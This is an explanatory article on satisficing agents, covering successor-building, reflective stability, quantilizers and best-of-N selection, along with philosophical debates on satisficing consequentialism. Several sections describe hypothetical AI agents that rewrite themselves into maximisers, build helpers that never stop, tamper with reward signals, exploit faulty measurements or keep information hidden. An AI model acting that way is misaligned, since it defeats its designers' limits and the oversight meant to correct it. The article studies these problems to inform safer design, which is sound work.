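Even if a designer prevents a satisficer from changing its own code, the satisficer might build a separate maximiser to do the work. One commenter thought this was the real problem, because a simple and effective way to get enough of something is often to build a "minion" that gathers as much of it as possible, and the minion may carry on after the satisficer has enough. Another pointed out that a helper could be very dangerous without being a maximiser, such as a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself.

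Capped utility doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an agent with utility capped at 9 can either make nine paperclips itself with probability 0.99, or build a helper that will make at least nine with probability 0.999 and then never stop. If failure means no paperclips, the two plans have expected utilities of 8.91 and 8.991, so the agent has to build the helper. An expected-utility satisficer with a threshold of 8.5 could make the paperclips itself.

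A ban on building maximisers would have to define what counts as one. Arbital warns that a satisficer might create parts that don't satisfice, within itself or in its surroundings, even without heavily rewriting itself. For example, it might write a search routine that looks for the best factory design. Forbidding all such routines would make the agent much less useful, so the ban would need some way to tell harmless routines from dangerous ones.

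### Reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable

A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve building a successor that follows the same rule. It is reflectively stable if the agent would approve only such successors. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the expected-utility satisficer as an example that is consistent but not stable. The satisficer will approve another satisficer that it expects to reach t, so its rule is consistent. It will also approve a maximiser that it expects to reach t, so its rule isn't stable.

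Armstrong disagreed about the first part. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, a 2017 post that also describes an agent with two bounds (see "Can the rule be repaired?"), denies that satisficers are reflectively consistent, because in some situations they prefer to become maximisers. The two claims are compatible when read carefully. Arbital claims that a satisficer can approve a similar successor, and does so whenever it expects that successor to do well enough, while Armstrong claims that it doesn't always do so. Sally, for example, can't approve a successor with her own threshold of 9, though she can approve a satisficer with a threshold of 10.

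Stability doesn't make an agent good. A paperclip maximiser is stable, since it would build only other paperclip maximisers. But if an agent's decision rule isn't stable, whatever its designer has shown about the agent may stop being true once it rewrites itself.

The risk builds up over repeated rewrites. Suppose a satisficer has a 1% chance of becoming a maximiser each time it rewrites itself, and that a maximiser never turns back. The chance that it has become a maximiser is 63% after 100 rewrites and 95% after 300.

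*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) supports that assumption for one kind of maximiser. If the agent starts with an optimal policy, foresees how rewriting itself will affect its later actions and judges the results by its present utility function, it will make only changes that keep its actions optimal. But a maximiser that ignores the effect on its later actions is indifferent to rewriting itself, and might damage its own circuits. One that judges future outcomes by its future utility function wants to give itself a function that rates every situation as perfect.

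### What can an agent prove about its successors?

Researchers call the study of agents that approve similar successors "tiling", because a property that passes from each agent to the next repeats like a tile on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper dealt mainly with agents that act only on proof. Löb's theorem limits these agents, because it implies that a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An agent that reasons in such a system therefore can't give general approval to a successor that relies on the same system. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) avoids this obstacle in a simple case by having the agent prove that proofs of safety will exist later.

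Demski and colleagues turned to agents that maximise expected utility, building on Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their first theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. For any policy in which a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, there is another in which it only pretends to, and then does whatever the rewired robot would have done. Both policies produce the same behaviour, so in a fair world they have the same expected utility, and the robot never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

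The same reasoning applies to a satisficer that chooses whole policies. If it can reach t with a policy that involves rewriting itself, it can also reach t by behaving the same way without the rewriting. Such a satisficer never needs to rewrite itself, which is why Sally could manage by choosing a policy before the show. But it may still choose to behave exactly like a maximiser, so this does little to reassure a designer who fears what a maximiser would do.

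Demski and colleagues found their first result unsatisfying because no realistic agent can choose its whole policy in one enormous calculation. A more realistic agent works out its response to each situation separately, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it presses red on the other occasion with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). So if q is above 2/3 it presses red, even though two greens would pay twice as much as two reds. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself as an agent that chooses whole policies.

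They proved that an agent of this second kind also has no strict preference for self-modification, but they had to rule out such coordination problems and make other strong assumptions. One is that each act of self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. Another is that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what it will choose, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

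In the original theorems, self-modifying actions are a separate class whose effects are certain. *Understanding trust project update*, which Demski wrote in January 2026, describes a sequel that relaxes these assumptions, so that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation. Demski calls the sequel an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε, so rewriting itself can look better than its other options by at most ε. Under further conditions, this apparent advantage shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. In one version, the agent has to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. The proofs still assume that a self-modification changes one response and not how the agent estimates values, so they don't yet cover a successor that makes its own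 estimates.

Demski has since moved further from decision theory. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes the current project as a study of when one learner with limited computing power should trust another. One learner represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other represents progress in AI.

### Can an agent test its successors?

An agent might not need a general theorem if it could test each proposed successor before switching to it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such test can be perfect. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Suppose the current program scores 0, and a test always reaches a verdict and approves exactly the programs that score 1. Someone could then write a program that runs this test on its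 own code, outputs 0 if the test approves it, and outputs 1 if the test rejects it. That program scores 0 if approved and 1 if rejected, so the test is wrong either way.

When the only scores are 0 and 1, improving on 0 is the same as reaching a threshold of 1, so the proof also applies to a satisficer's test. Randomising the test doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

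A satisficer can often manage with an imperfect test of its successors. If staying as it is would be good enough, it can reject every successor it has doubts about. Sally can't do that, because she has to find an acceptable change before the show. Moser and colleagues also proved that no search procedure that always finishes can guarantee both that it never picks a bad program and that it finds a good one whenever one is on its list of proposals. Sally's case can be solved with a little arithmetic, but an agent in her position with a complicated list of successors might have no reliable way to choose. Even a perfect test of whether successors are good enough wouldn't exclude maximisers, since a maximiser can reach the threshold too.

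Both guarantees become possible if the agent runs each candidate on a finite list for a limited time, but they then apply only to the candidates' scores within that time. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates that each raise this limited score and lower the true score.

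## Can it be rational, or right, to pass over a better option one knows of?

The time and effort of searching explain why someone might stop before finding the best option, but not why she would pass over a better option that she already knows about and could choose just as easily. A satisficer may do this when it flips the coin although a better sure plan is available. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be rational. Whether it can be morally right is a separate question, because someone else may end up worse off.

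### Turning down a free snack

In 1984 Michael Slote and Philip Pettit debated the question in a pair of papers, both titled *Satisficing Consequentialism*. Slote described someone who has had a good lunch and isn't hungry. He would enjoy a snack, and there is a free one within reach, but he is content without it and leaves it. He isn't dieting or saving it for a colleague. Slote thought he was being moderate, not irrational. In another of Slote's examples, a man selling his house accepts a fair offer although he expects he could get more by holding out.

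Pettit accepted that a person may settle for a good-enough option when he doesn't know what else is available. But if he knows that A is better than B and can have either, he can't defend taking B by saying it is good enough, since A is good enough too and has more in its favour. On this view, the man who leaves the snack either has made a small mistake or has some other reason to refuse. Perhaps snacks make him sluggish, in which case eating one wasn't the better option.

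Slote's 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing* accepts part of this. We always have some reason to choose the better option, Slote wrote, but not needing it is a reason to decline. (Slote later changed his views again.)

The snack example may also appeal to us partly because of the kind of good involved. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka finds a fixed standard of "good enough" very attractive for subjective goods such as happiness, but warns that a principle can suit one kind of good and not another. For example, Nietzsche thought that a society should make its few most excellent members as excellent as possible. We can understand someone wanting that if excellence is what matters, but the claim that a society should maximise the happiness of its happiest members has no appeal at all.

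### Taking less for a reason, or because less is enough

Pettit's reply works against only one kind of person who takes less than the best option. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, compares Mary and Suzy. We can suppose that both know exactly what their options are and how good each one is. Mary wants as much good as she can get, but takes less because something else also matters to her. Suzy takes less because she doesn't want any more than that.

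Mary's choice is easy to defend. She might favour her own family over strangers who would benefit more, or refuse to violate someone's rights for a better result. She might be choosing between two goods that have no common scale, so that getting the most of one means accepting less of the other. Or a genie might offer her any level of well-being she names, and because there is no highest level, she could always have had more.

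None of these reasons helps Suzy, and Tucker counts only Suzy as a satisficer. Putting your family first, for instance, gives you no reason to want merely enough for everyone else. Tucker concludes that nearly everyone who claims to defend satisficing has really defended people like Mary. That includes Slote, whose moderate man has a reason to decline the snack, namely that he doesn't need it. (Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, reads Slote's 1984 paper the other way, as a defence of gratuitously picking worse options.)

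The most common objection to Suzy's choice has two premises. The first is that if one option is better than another, there is a reason to choose it. The second is that if there is a reason to choose an option, she may decline it only if she has an opposing reason. Suzy has no opposing reason, so on this argument she chooses badly.

Tucker accepts the first premise but rejects the second, because there are two kinds of reason. The pain of an operation makes it wrong to have one unless something outweighs the pain, such as saving your life. Other reasons may only make a choice acceptable, without making it wrong to choose differently. Tucker proposes that a possible improvement to your life is the first kind of reason until you are flourishing, and the second kind after that.

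Suppose it takes nine million units of well-being to flourish. Suzy must then accept an improvement from eight million to nine million, other things being equal, but she may decline one more unit. Because the size of the improvement makes no difference under the proposal, she may also decline a billion more, which is much harder to accept.

Ben Bradley objects that Suzy's choice is gratuitous because she has no reason not to take the best option. Tucker answers that nine million units of well-being are an excellent reason to choose the option that contains them, and therefore to leave the other one. A single reason can support two incompatible choices. If you can give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack, those units justify helping Joe as much as they justify helping Jack. But you lose nothing by helping one rather than the other, whereas Suzy gives up a unit. The comparison shows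 that one reason can support both options when they are equally good, but Bradley and Tucker disagree about options that are not equally good.

Michael Byron and others have objected that a satisficer acts against her own goal. This would be true of Suzy if she wanted as much well-being as possible, but she only wants at least nine million units, and she gets them. Tucker thinks all three objections fail, but concedes that nobody has yet given a good argument in Suzy's favour.

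### Tenenbaum's dilemma

In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum (2015) presents a dilemma for people who want to make satisficing a standard of rationality. They can adopt either a general rule that always lets you choose an option simply because it reaches a threshold, or a restricted rule that lets you do this only in some situations.

The general rule gives the wrong answer in very simple cases. If a shop sells two ice creams that cost the same and are equally fattening, but one is better, it's hard to see why you should be free to take the worse one just because it is good enough. If a buyer lets you choose between $150,000 and $160,000 for your house, it would be irrational to pick the lower price, however satisfactory it may be.

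The restricted rule gives better answers. If you have bought the worse ice cream and a delivery of the good one arrives as you are leaving the shop, you may reasonably keep walking, even though the shop gives refunds without asking questions. You may also reasonably accept $150,000 for the house today instead of waiting for $160,000, because waiting would mean weeks of anxiety. But a maximiser can explain both choices. In each case you satisfice about one thing, the ice cream or the price, to get as much as possible of what you want overall, including an easy life.

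A defender of satisficing might point out that holding out for a higher price would be just as reasonable as selling now. A maximiser seems able to say this only if selling and waiting have exactly the same value, which is unlikely. Tenenbaum replies on the maximiser's behalf that the best rule of thumb for selling a house may be too coarse to distinguish the two choices, or that your preferences between money and convenience may be too imprecise to rank them.

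The dilemma counts against treating the expected-utility satisficer's rule as a general standard of rationality. It also counts against Tucker's proposal, which allows someone who is already flourishing to take the worse ice cream for no further reason. It doesn't count against Simon's house-seller, because he would take the $160,000 if he had both offers at once. It doesn't count against an agent with capped utility either, because if money above $150,000 is worth nothing to you, $160,000 isn't a better offer.

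Tenenbaum thinks that one kind of satisficing escapes the dilemma. Imagine a woman who wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing, but can't train while she sings. At any moment she would rather sing for one more second than start training, and one second makes no difference to her chances in the marathon. But if she follows that preference every time, she will never train, and she would much rather run the marathon than have all that extra singing. So she has to stop singing at some point, although no particular second is the right one and singing for another second would be better whenever she stops.

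A maximiser might answer that each second must make some difference. If missing 100 hours of training lowers her chance of finishing from 90% to 40%, each second lowers it by about 0.00014 percentage points on average, and she should stop when singing for another second is worth less than that. This calculation needs an exchange rate between singing and marathons. Tenenbaum argues that wanting both doesn't give her one, and that she can be perfectly rational without it. A decision theorist could produce a rate by asking her to choose between hundreds of imaginary gambles, but her answers might not reflect anything she cares about.

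She can instead aim for enough singing and enough training. Succeeding then means reaching two rough minimums, even for someone with unlimited time to calculate. Because the minimums are vague, Tenenbaum accepts that no precise threshold on utility can express the rule. This is therefore a defence of aiming for enough, but not of the expected-utility satisficer.

### Why settle for less than the best in ethics?

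Consequentialists judge acts by how good their results are, and most have held that we must always do whatever has the best results. Slater (2023), in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, notes that this makes going to the cinema or buying a spare pair of shoes wrong, because the time and money could do more good elsewhere. Many people think that morality can't be so demanding. One way to make consequentialism less demanding, as Turri explains, is to give extra weight to how much an act burdens the person who does it. Another is satisficing consequentialism, which holds that an act is permissible if its results are good enough. This allows for supererogation, which means doing more good than duty requires.

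This motive comes from cases in which the better act would require a large sacrifice from the agent. But the simple form of satisficing consequentialism judges acts only by their results, so it also excuses someone who could have done better without sacrificing anything.

Tim Mulgan used this gap in 2001 to argue that the theory permits murder. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff, and a bystander can stop it in several ways. Bob, an innocent man, is standing nearby. None of the options requires a sacrifice from the bystander. *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily*, John Turri's 2005 reply to Mulgan, lists the outcome of each option.

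| Act | Deaths | Lives saved, minus Bob if he dies |
|---|---|---|
| Throw a heavy sandbag | 0 | 10 |
| Shoot Bob, whose body stops the trolley | 1 (Bob) | 9 |
| Throw a lighter sandbag | 2 passengers | 8 |
| Throw Bob in front of the trolley | 2 (Bob and a passenger) | 8 |
| Do nothing | 10 passengers | 0 |

If saving nine lives is good enough, the bystander may shoot Bob even though she could use the heavy sandbag lying at her feet. But she may not throw the lighter sandbag, which would save eight people without killing anyone. Lowering the threshold to eight permits throwing the lighter sandbag, but also permits throwing Bob at the trolley. Raising it above nine permits only the heavy sandbag, so she must do the best she can, as maximising requires.

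Mulgan argues that any threshold low enough to permit ordinary people to keep most of their money will also permit terrible acts that happen to leave total value high, while any threshold strict enough to rule those acts out makes morality hardly less demanding. Case goes further in *Rethinking Demandingness*, denying that satisficing consequentialism is any less demanding than the maximising kind.

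Setting the threshold as a percentage of the best possible result doesn't help. With 1,000 people aboard and a threshold of 90%, the bystander would be allowed to stop the trolley in a way that killed 100 people on the ground.

Maximising consequentialists have to defend some killings too. The usual example is a surgeon who could secretly kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. But as Slater points out, they can at least say that the killing leads to the best result. Someone who shoots Bob when a heavy sandbag is within reach can't say this, because using the sandbag would have led to a better result.

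Bradley's 2006 paper *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* extended the objection to what Bradley calls the gratuitous prevention of goodness. Suppose ten patients will recover if everyone leaves them alone, and nine recoveries are good enough. Satisficing consequentialism then permits a visitor to steal one patient's medicine and throw it away, even though he gains nothing and all ten would recover if he stayed at home. Bradley tried several ways of setting the threshold, including a separate threshold for each person affected, and nearly all of them permitted acts like this. One version avoided the problem by allowing the agent to do less than the best only to spare himself a sacrifice, but it permitted selfish acts that are plainly wrong.

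### Falling short only to avoid a cost

In 2010 Jason Rogers proposed a more careful version of the theory. *Accommodating Options* quotes the principle in full. An act is right if it has the best possible results. It is also right if it passes three tests:

1. Its result is worth at least n, a fixed threshold.
2. It leaves things no worse than they were before.
3. Every better act would either leave the agent significantly worse off than she was, or be only slightly better.

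The third test forbids the bystander from shooting Bob, because she would lose nothing by throwing the heavy sandbag, which saves another life. The visitor who steals the medicine also fails the test, because the visitor would have lost nothing by leaving the patients alone. In Tucker's terms, Rogers no longer defends Suzy, since an agent may now turn down a much better result only if she has something of her own to lose.

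However, this protection holds only if the better act requires little sacrifice from the agent. Suppose throwing the heavy sandbag would break the bystander's arm, and that we measure "no worse than before" against what would have happened if she had done nothing. Shooting Bob now passes all three tests, provided nine lives are enough, because the only better act would leave her significantly worse off. Rogers could instead use the situation before the trolley fell as the baseline, when everybody was still alive, but then throwing the lighter sandbag would fail too, because two people die.

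*Accommodating Options* makes a different objection, that the principle forbids people to neglect themselves. Someone choosing a holiday would have a fairly good time in Belgium and a much better one in Fiji. Under the principle, she has a moral duty to go to Fiji, because going there wouldn't leave her worse off than she is now. The principle also makes it wrong for her to give up Fiji to pay for a friend's trip to Belgium, if the friend would enjoy that trip appreciably less than she would enjoy Fiji. Most people would say that choosing Belgium for herself is silly at worst and that paying for her friend's trip is generous.

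The threshold n also creates problems. If no available act reaches n, the agent must do whatever is best, even if that means dying to save someone whose life would go very slightly better than her own. The theory was meant to remove such demands, but it still makes them when things are worst. The principle also doesn't explain why n should be one number rather than another.

### Falling short only to avoid an effort

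Chappell drops the threshold on results and puts a limit on how much willpower morality can demand. Call this limit the effort ceiling, X. An act is permissible if nothing else the agent could do with the same willpower, or with X if that is more, would do more good. Here is how this works with a ceiling of 3, in made-up units:

| Act | Willpower needed | Lives saved | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
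| Give nothing | 0 | 0 | No |
| Give a little to a poor charity | 3 | 1 | No |
| Give a little to a good charity | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Give a lot to a poor charity | 8 | 5 | No |
| Give a lot to a good charity | 8 | 10 | Yes |

On the view Chappell describes as constrained maximising, an agent must choose the best option available within a limit on effort. Nobody has to give a lot to charity, but anyone who does has to give it to the good charity. The view also rules out interfering with the ten patients in Bradley's cases, since leaving them alone takes no willpower.

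Chappell measures willpower rather than money or comfort because the effort an act takes doesn't always match what the agent loses by it. Deciding to give away a large part of your savings is hard if you have never considered it. But suppose you set up the same payment while sleepwalking, and half-dreamed about it until you got used to the idea. Letting the payment go through would cost you just as much money, but it would probably take less effort. Exercise, by contrast, does a lazy person good, and he may even enjoy it, but getting himself to the gym is still hard.

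Unlike Rogers's n, the ceiling also has a stated basis. It is the amount of effort a person must be willing to make to avoid blame for caring too little about others. A selfish person has to make a greater effort than a kind one to treat people decently, so his ceiling is higher. If he later becomes kinder, and decent behaviour takes a quarter of the effort it once did, his ceiling falls to a quarter of what it was. Because the ceiling is defined in terms of blame, Chappell needs an account of blame that doesn't already depend on knowing which acts are permissible. Some philosophers instead explain blame as the proper response to an impermissible act.

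Some of the verdicts are still severe. Chappell considers a man who has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions. He can save either five strangers or his best friend, and he knows that if his friend dies, he will grieve for the rest of his life once the pill wears off. Choosing the strangers takes him no effort now, so he must choose them. Chappell accepts this verdict, assuming that saving the strangers is the better result.

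The objection Chappell takes most seriously concerns hobbies. Training for a marathon or practising the violin takes willpower, and someone could nearly always do more good with the same willpower, so the theory seems to forbid both. Chappell suggests that giving up one hobby may be easy, but that the theory would really require never again putting effort into anything but morality, which would be very hard. He admits that this is only a sketch of an answer.

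### Does the bystander still get away with murder?

Slater argues that Chappell's version permits murder after all, because it compares an act only with others that take no more effort. Slater starts from Joe Horton's case in which a building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child and have your arms crushed, or save both and have your arms crushed. You don't have to sacrifice your arms, but if you do, it would be wrong to save only one child. Chappell's rule also forbids saving only one, since saving both takes no more effort.

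Slater then makes saving both children slightly harder by giving the second child a cold that you know you'll catch. Saving only one is now the most good you can do with exactly that much effort, so the rule permits you to lose your arms, save one child and leave the other to die to avoid a cold. Raising the ceiling won't help, because we wouldn't blame you for doing nothing.

To turn the case into one of murder, Slater replaces the single child with Bob. The bystander can stop the trolley only by making a terrible sacrifice, so she is allowed to do nothing. If she does act, shooting Bob is slightly easier than pushing the heavy sandbag, and the rule permits her to shoot him.

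An obvious repair is to forbid passing over a better act that needs roughly the same effort. But the boundary of "roughly the same" is unclear. Suppose any donation from £50 to £99 feels equally hard to a donor, while £100 feels harder. £50 saves a child, every further penny does a tiny amount of good, and £100 saves a second child. The repaired rule requires her to give £99 instead of £50, but not to give the one extra pound that would save the second child. If she has to compare again from £99, she must give £100, and then perhaps £150, so the demands that satisficing was supposed to limit gradually return.

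A better repair weighs the extra good against the extra effort. It requires you to save the second child, since a life is worth far more than the trouble of a cold. Slater finds this promising but offers a counterexample. The bystander can reach either the sandbag or a gun, and she will lose her legs either way. She has hated Bob for years, so walking to the sandbag takes enormous willpower, far more than walking to the gun. If the difference in effort is large enough, the rule lets her kill Bob because she hates him. Measuring the effort a typical person would need instead would forbid the murder, but it would give up much of the reason for counting willpower, which was to avoid demanding too much of the particular person who has to act.

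A satisficer could add a rule against killing. Tucker observes that satisficing is compatible with reasons other than the amount of good an act does. But the theory would then no longer be purely consequentialist, and the rule wouldn't help the second child, whom nobody kills.

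## Can the rule be repaired?

Designers who want an agent to stop short of maximising have proposed several replacements for the satisficer's rule. A good replacement would stop the agent from choosing a worse coin flip over a sure plan, without turning it back into a maximiser.

### Swapping only for something better

A meliorizer starts with a plan, which may be to do nothing, and replaces it only when it finds one with a higher expected utility. In effect, it is a satisficer whose threshold is the value of the plan it already has. It would swap plan B, whose coin flip averages 10.5, for plan A, which gives 12 for certain, but it wouldn't swap A for B. It ends up with the best plan it has looked at, much like Simon's "the best so far".

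This rising threshold helps only once the agent has a good plan. Suppose an asteroid is about to kall all eight billion people on Earth, and the agent's current plan is to do nothing. It then thinks of a plan that moves 1,000 people into a deep shelter and switches the agent off. The agent adopts this plan because it is better than saving nobody, although with more thought it might have found a way to deflect the asteroid. It would also have accepted a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of deflecting the asteroid, which would save 8,000 lives on average.

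The agent would probably do better if it kept comparing plans before acting, but the longer it compares them, the more it behaves like a maximiser. An agent that can rewrite itself could also become a program that saves 1,000 people and then stops, because that is an improvement on doing nothing. It would then never make another improvement. It could also become a maximiser, since that would usually count as an improvement too.

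A meliorizer also accepts the same long shots as a maximiser, such as the one for which the paperclip agent would give up its nine certain paperclips. And if it relied on a measured score, it could mistake harmful changes for improvements. It would make every one of Moser and colleagues' updates, which raise the measured score but lower the true one.

### Drawing from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 to address problems like the one described in MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015). A maximiser told to make money on the stock market ignores whether it causes a crash, because its utility function counts only the money.

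A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designer trusts, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to how common each is. With q = 1, it imitates the traders. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximiser that considers only trades that humans might make.

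Randomness alone doesn't make this safer than an ordinary satisficer. What helps is a limit on how much more likely any action can become. Let P(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1, which means dividing each by q. So for every action

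Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number that isn't negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If a trader would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% would cause it at most one time in 10,000. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful or how harmful they are.

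Here is a case with made-up numbers and q = 1%:

| Kind of trade | Share of the traders' trades | Average profit | Share of the quantilizer's trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9999% | $100 | 0% |
| Shrewd | 1% | $500 | 99.99% |
| Crashes the market | 0.0001% | $1,000,000 | 0.01% |

The traders make $105 per trade on average and the quantilizer makes $600. A maximiser would crash the market every time, while the quantilizer crashes it one time in 10,000. That is the highest rate the bound allows, because the crash is the most profitable trade and so falls in the top 1%.

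Whether the extra profit is worth the extra risk depends on how bad the crash is. Ryan Carey worked out the conditions in *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 forum post. If actions drawn from the trusted distribution do hidden harm of k on average, the quantilizer can guarantee a net result of at least its own average utility minus k/q. Suppose a crash costs everyone else $2 million. The traders then do $2 of hidden harm per trade and the quantilizer does $200, which leaves net gains of $103 for the traders and $400 for the quantilizer. If a crash costs $10 million, the quantilizer loses $400 per trade after counting the harm, while the traders still gain $95, so it would be better to imitate them. Carey concludes that, in general, quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one, and that otherwise imitation is best.

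Taylor also proved that quantilizing achieves the most utility possible for an agent that gives no action more than 1/q times its trusted probability. An agent that breaks this limit for even one action loses the guarantee, because all the harm might come from that action. Carey points out that many apparently cautious designs break the limit. For example, an agent that maximises utility minus a penalty for unusual actions will still tend to settle on one action, which may be the disastrous one.

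Quantilizers are also more reflectively stable than satisficers. Arbital notes that a satisficer is indifferent between rewriting itself as a maximiser and taking any other good-enough action, but a quantilizer is not. If the people it imitates would build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% builds one at most one time in 10,000.

### Where the quantilizer's bound runs out

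The bound applies to one decision, and real agents make many. If a lock opens after the right sequence of 20 left or right turns, someone turning it at random would open it about one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = ½ that chooses each turn separately can at most double the probability of any turn. Each correct turn has a probability of ½, so doubling it makes that turn certain. If the correct turn always ranks higher, the agent therefore opens the lock every time. Over n separate decisions, the factor of 1/q becomes (1/q)ⁿ. At q = 1%, three decisions are enough to make a one-in-a-million sequence certain.

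The agent could instead quantilize once, over whole sequences of actions. With q = ½ it would open the lock at most about twice in a million attempts. But it would have to rank a very large number of sequences. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) gives an efficient method for a large class of many-step decisions, but the method requires the hidden harms of separate steps to be independent of one another. The lock breaks this assumption, because no single turn does any harm.

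Another objection, from Arbital, is that good plans may be rare in the trusted distribution. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become, including good ones. If people would come up with a cure for some disease one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% finds it at most one time in 10,000. Setting q to one in a million would let the agent choose the cure every time, but it would also let the agent choose an equally rare disaster every time. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well.

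Carey points out a less obvious problem: ordinary actions may also do good that the utility function leaves out, and Taylor's bound limits hidden harm without preserving hidden benefits. In a different market, for example, 1% of the traders' trades might each do $1,000 of unnoticed good and another 1% might each do $1,000 of unnoticed harm, so that these effects cancel out. But if the harmful trades happen to be the most profitable, a quantilizer with q = 1% makes only those, and does $1,000 of harm per trade. This doesn't break the bound, because the traders do $10 of harm per trade on average and the bound allows 100 times that. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

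The designer also needs a source for the trusted distribution, and the obvious one is a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows why this weakens the guarantee. An imitator trained on limited data can't rule out every action that the people it imitates would never take, so it gives some of those actions a meaningful probability. An agent that stays close to the imitator may therefore do things those people never would. If traders would never crash the market but the imitator gives a crash a one-in-a-million chance, the quantilizer may crash it one time in 10,000.

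### How hard should an agent select?

Much of the newer work deals with the same trade-off. An agent that selects more strongly for a high measured reward gets more of what it measures, but it also exploits errors in the measurement more. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gave an early analysis. Suppose an agent observes a reward of at least 0.8 in each of 100 states, but five of these states are faulty and have a true reward of zero. If the other 95 readings are accurate, an agent that picks one of the 100 states at random gets a true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 on average. An agent that picks the state with the highest reading may end up in a faulty state every time.

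Random choice works here because accurate high rewards outnumber faulty ones. This may be true of some tasks. In a boat-racing game where an agent learned to circle for points instead of finishing, circling scored only about 20% more than winning. But an agent that can tamper with its own reward signal may score far higher than it could without tampering, and a very selective quantilizer would then choose only among actions that tamper.

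Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, offer theorems as a reason to limit optimisation. In one of their models, the world has finitely many states and people value none of them as perfect. An agent's values can then agree with people's about every state but one and still lead to the worst possible outcome if the agent optimises hard enough. Their example is a railway junction with two trains:

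| Setting of the junction | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

A maximiser crashes the trains, and Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as one remedy. But a quantilizer helps little here without a suitable distribution. If it treats all four settings as equally common and draws from the top half, it crashes the trains half the time. If it instead imitates signallers who cause a crash one time in a million, it causes one at most twice in a million. The theorem shows that such harmful values can pass a test that allows one disagreement, but not that training is likely to produce them.

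*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents with imperfect goals. A capable enough agent causes catastrophe unless its designers specify its goal in astronomical detail, but an agent that stays close enough to a base distribution can improve on the status quo. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

How small q can safely be depends on whether extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors in measuring them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studied what happens to the true goal as an agent selects a smaller top fraction by a measured score. Stronger selection keeps helping when extremely good outcomes are more common, but as extreme errors become relatively more common, it stops helping and eventually does harm. A designer who doesn't know which case applies can't assume that moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% is an improvement.

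Language models already use a rough equivalent of quantilizing called best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one a separate scoring model rates highest. This can make no answer more than N times as likely as it would be in ordinary sampling, so choosing the best of 100 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard by an imperfect score must make the answers worse. It also introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding how hard to select. In the paper's experiments, hedging did significantly better than standard best-of-N with little extra computation.

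### A ceiling as well as a floor

Stuart Armstrong's 2017 post *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes an agent that keeps its expected utility between a floor and a ceiling. Suppose the agent must expect at least 8 paperclips and at most 10. It could make 9 by hand, or become a maximiser and expect 12. A satisficer with a threshold of 8 could do either, but the ceiling rules out the second option, so this agent keeps making paperclips by hand.

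This shows that an agent that doesn't maximise need not turn into one that does, but it doesn't make the agent moderate. The agent could build the maximiser and switch it on with a probability of ¾, which gives an expected ¾ × 12 = 9 paperclips and falls within the range. Three times in four, this would produce the outcome the ceiling was supposed to prevent. If a maximiser was expected to make only 9.5 paperclips, perhaps because raw materials were scarce, the agent could switch it on with certainty and still be within the range.

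The ceiling also gives the agent odd reasons to avoid or distort information, if it has to keep its estimate within the range over time. Suppose a machine in the next room has made either 12 paperclips, with probability ¾, or none. The agent expects 9, which is within its range. Opening the door would change its estimate to 12 or 0, both outside the range, so the agent has a reason to keep the door shut.

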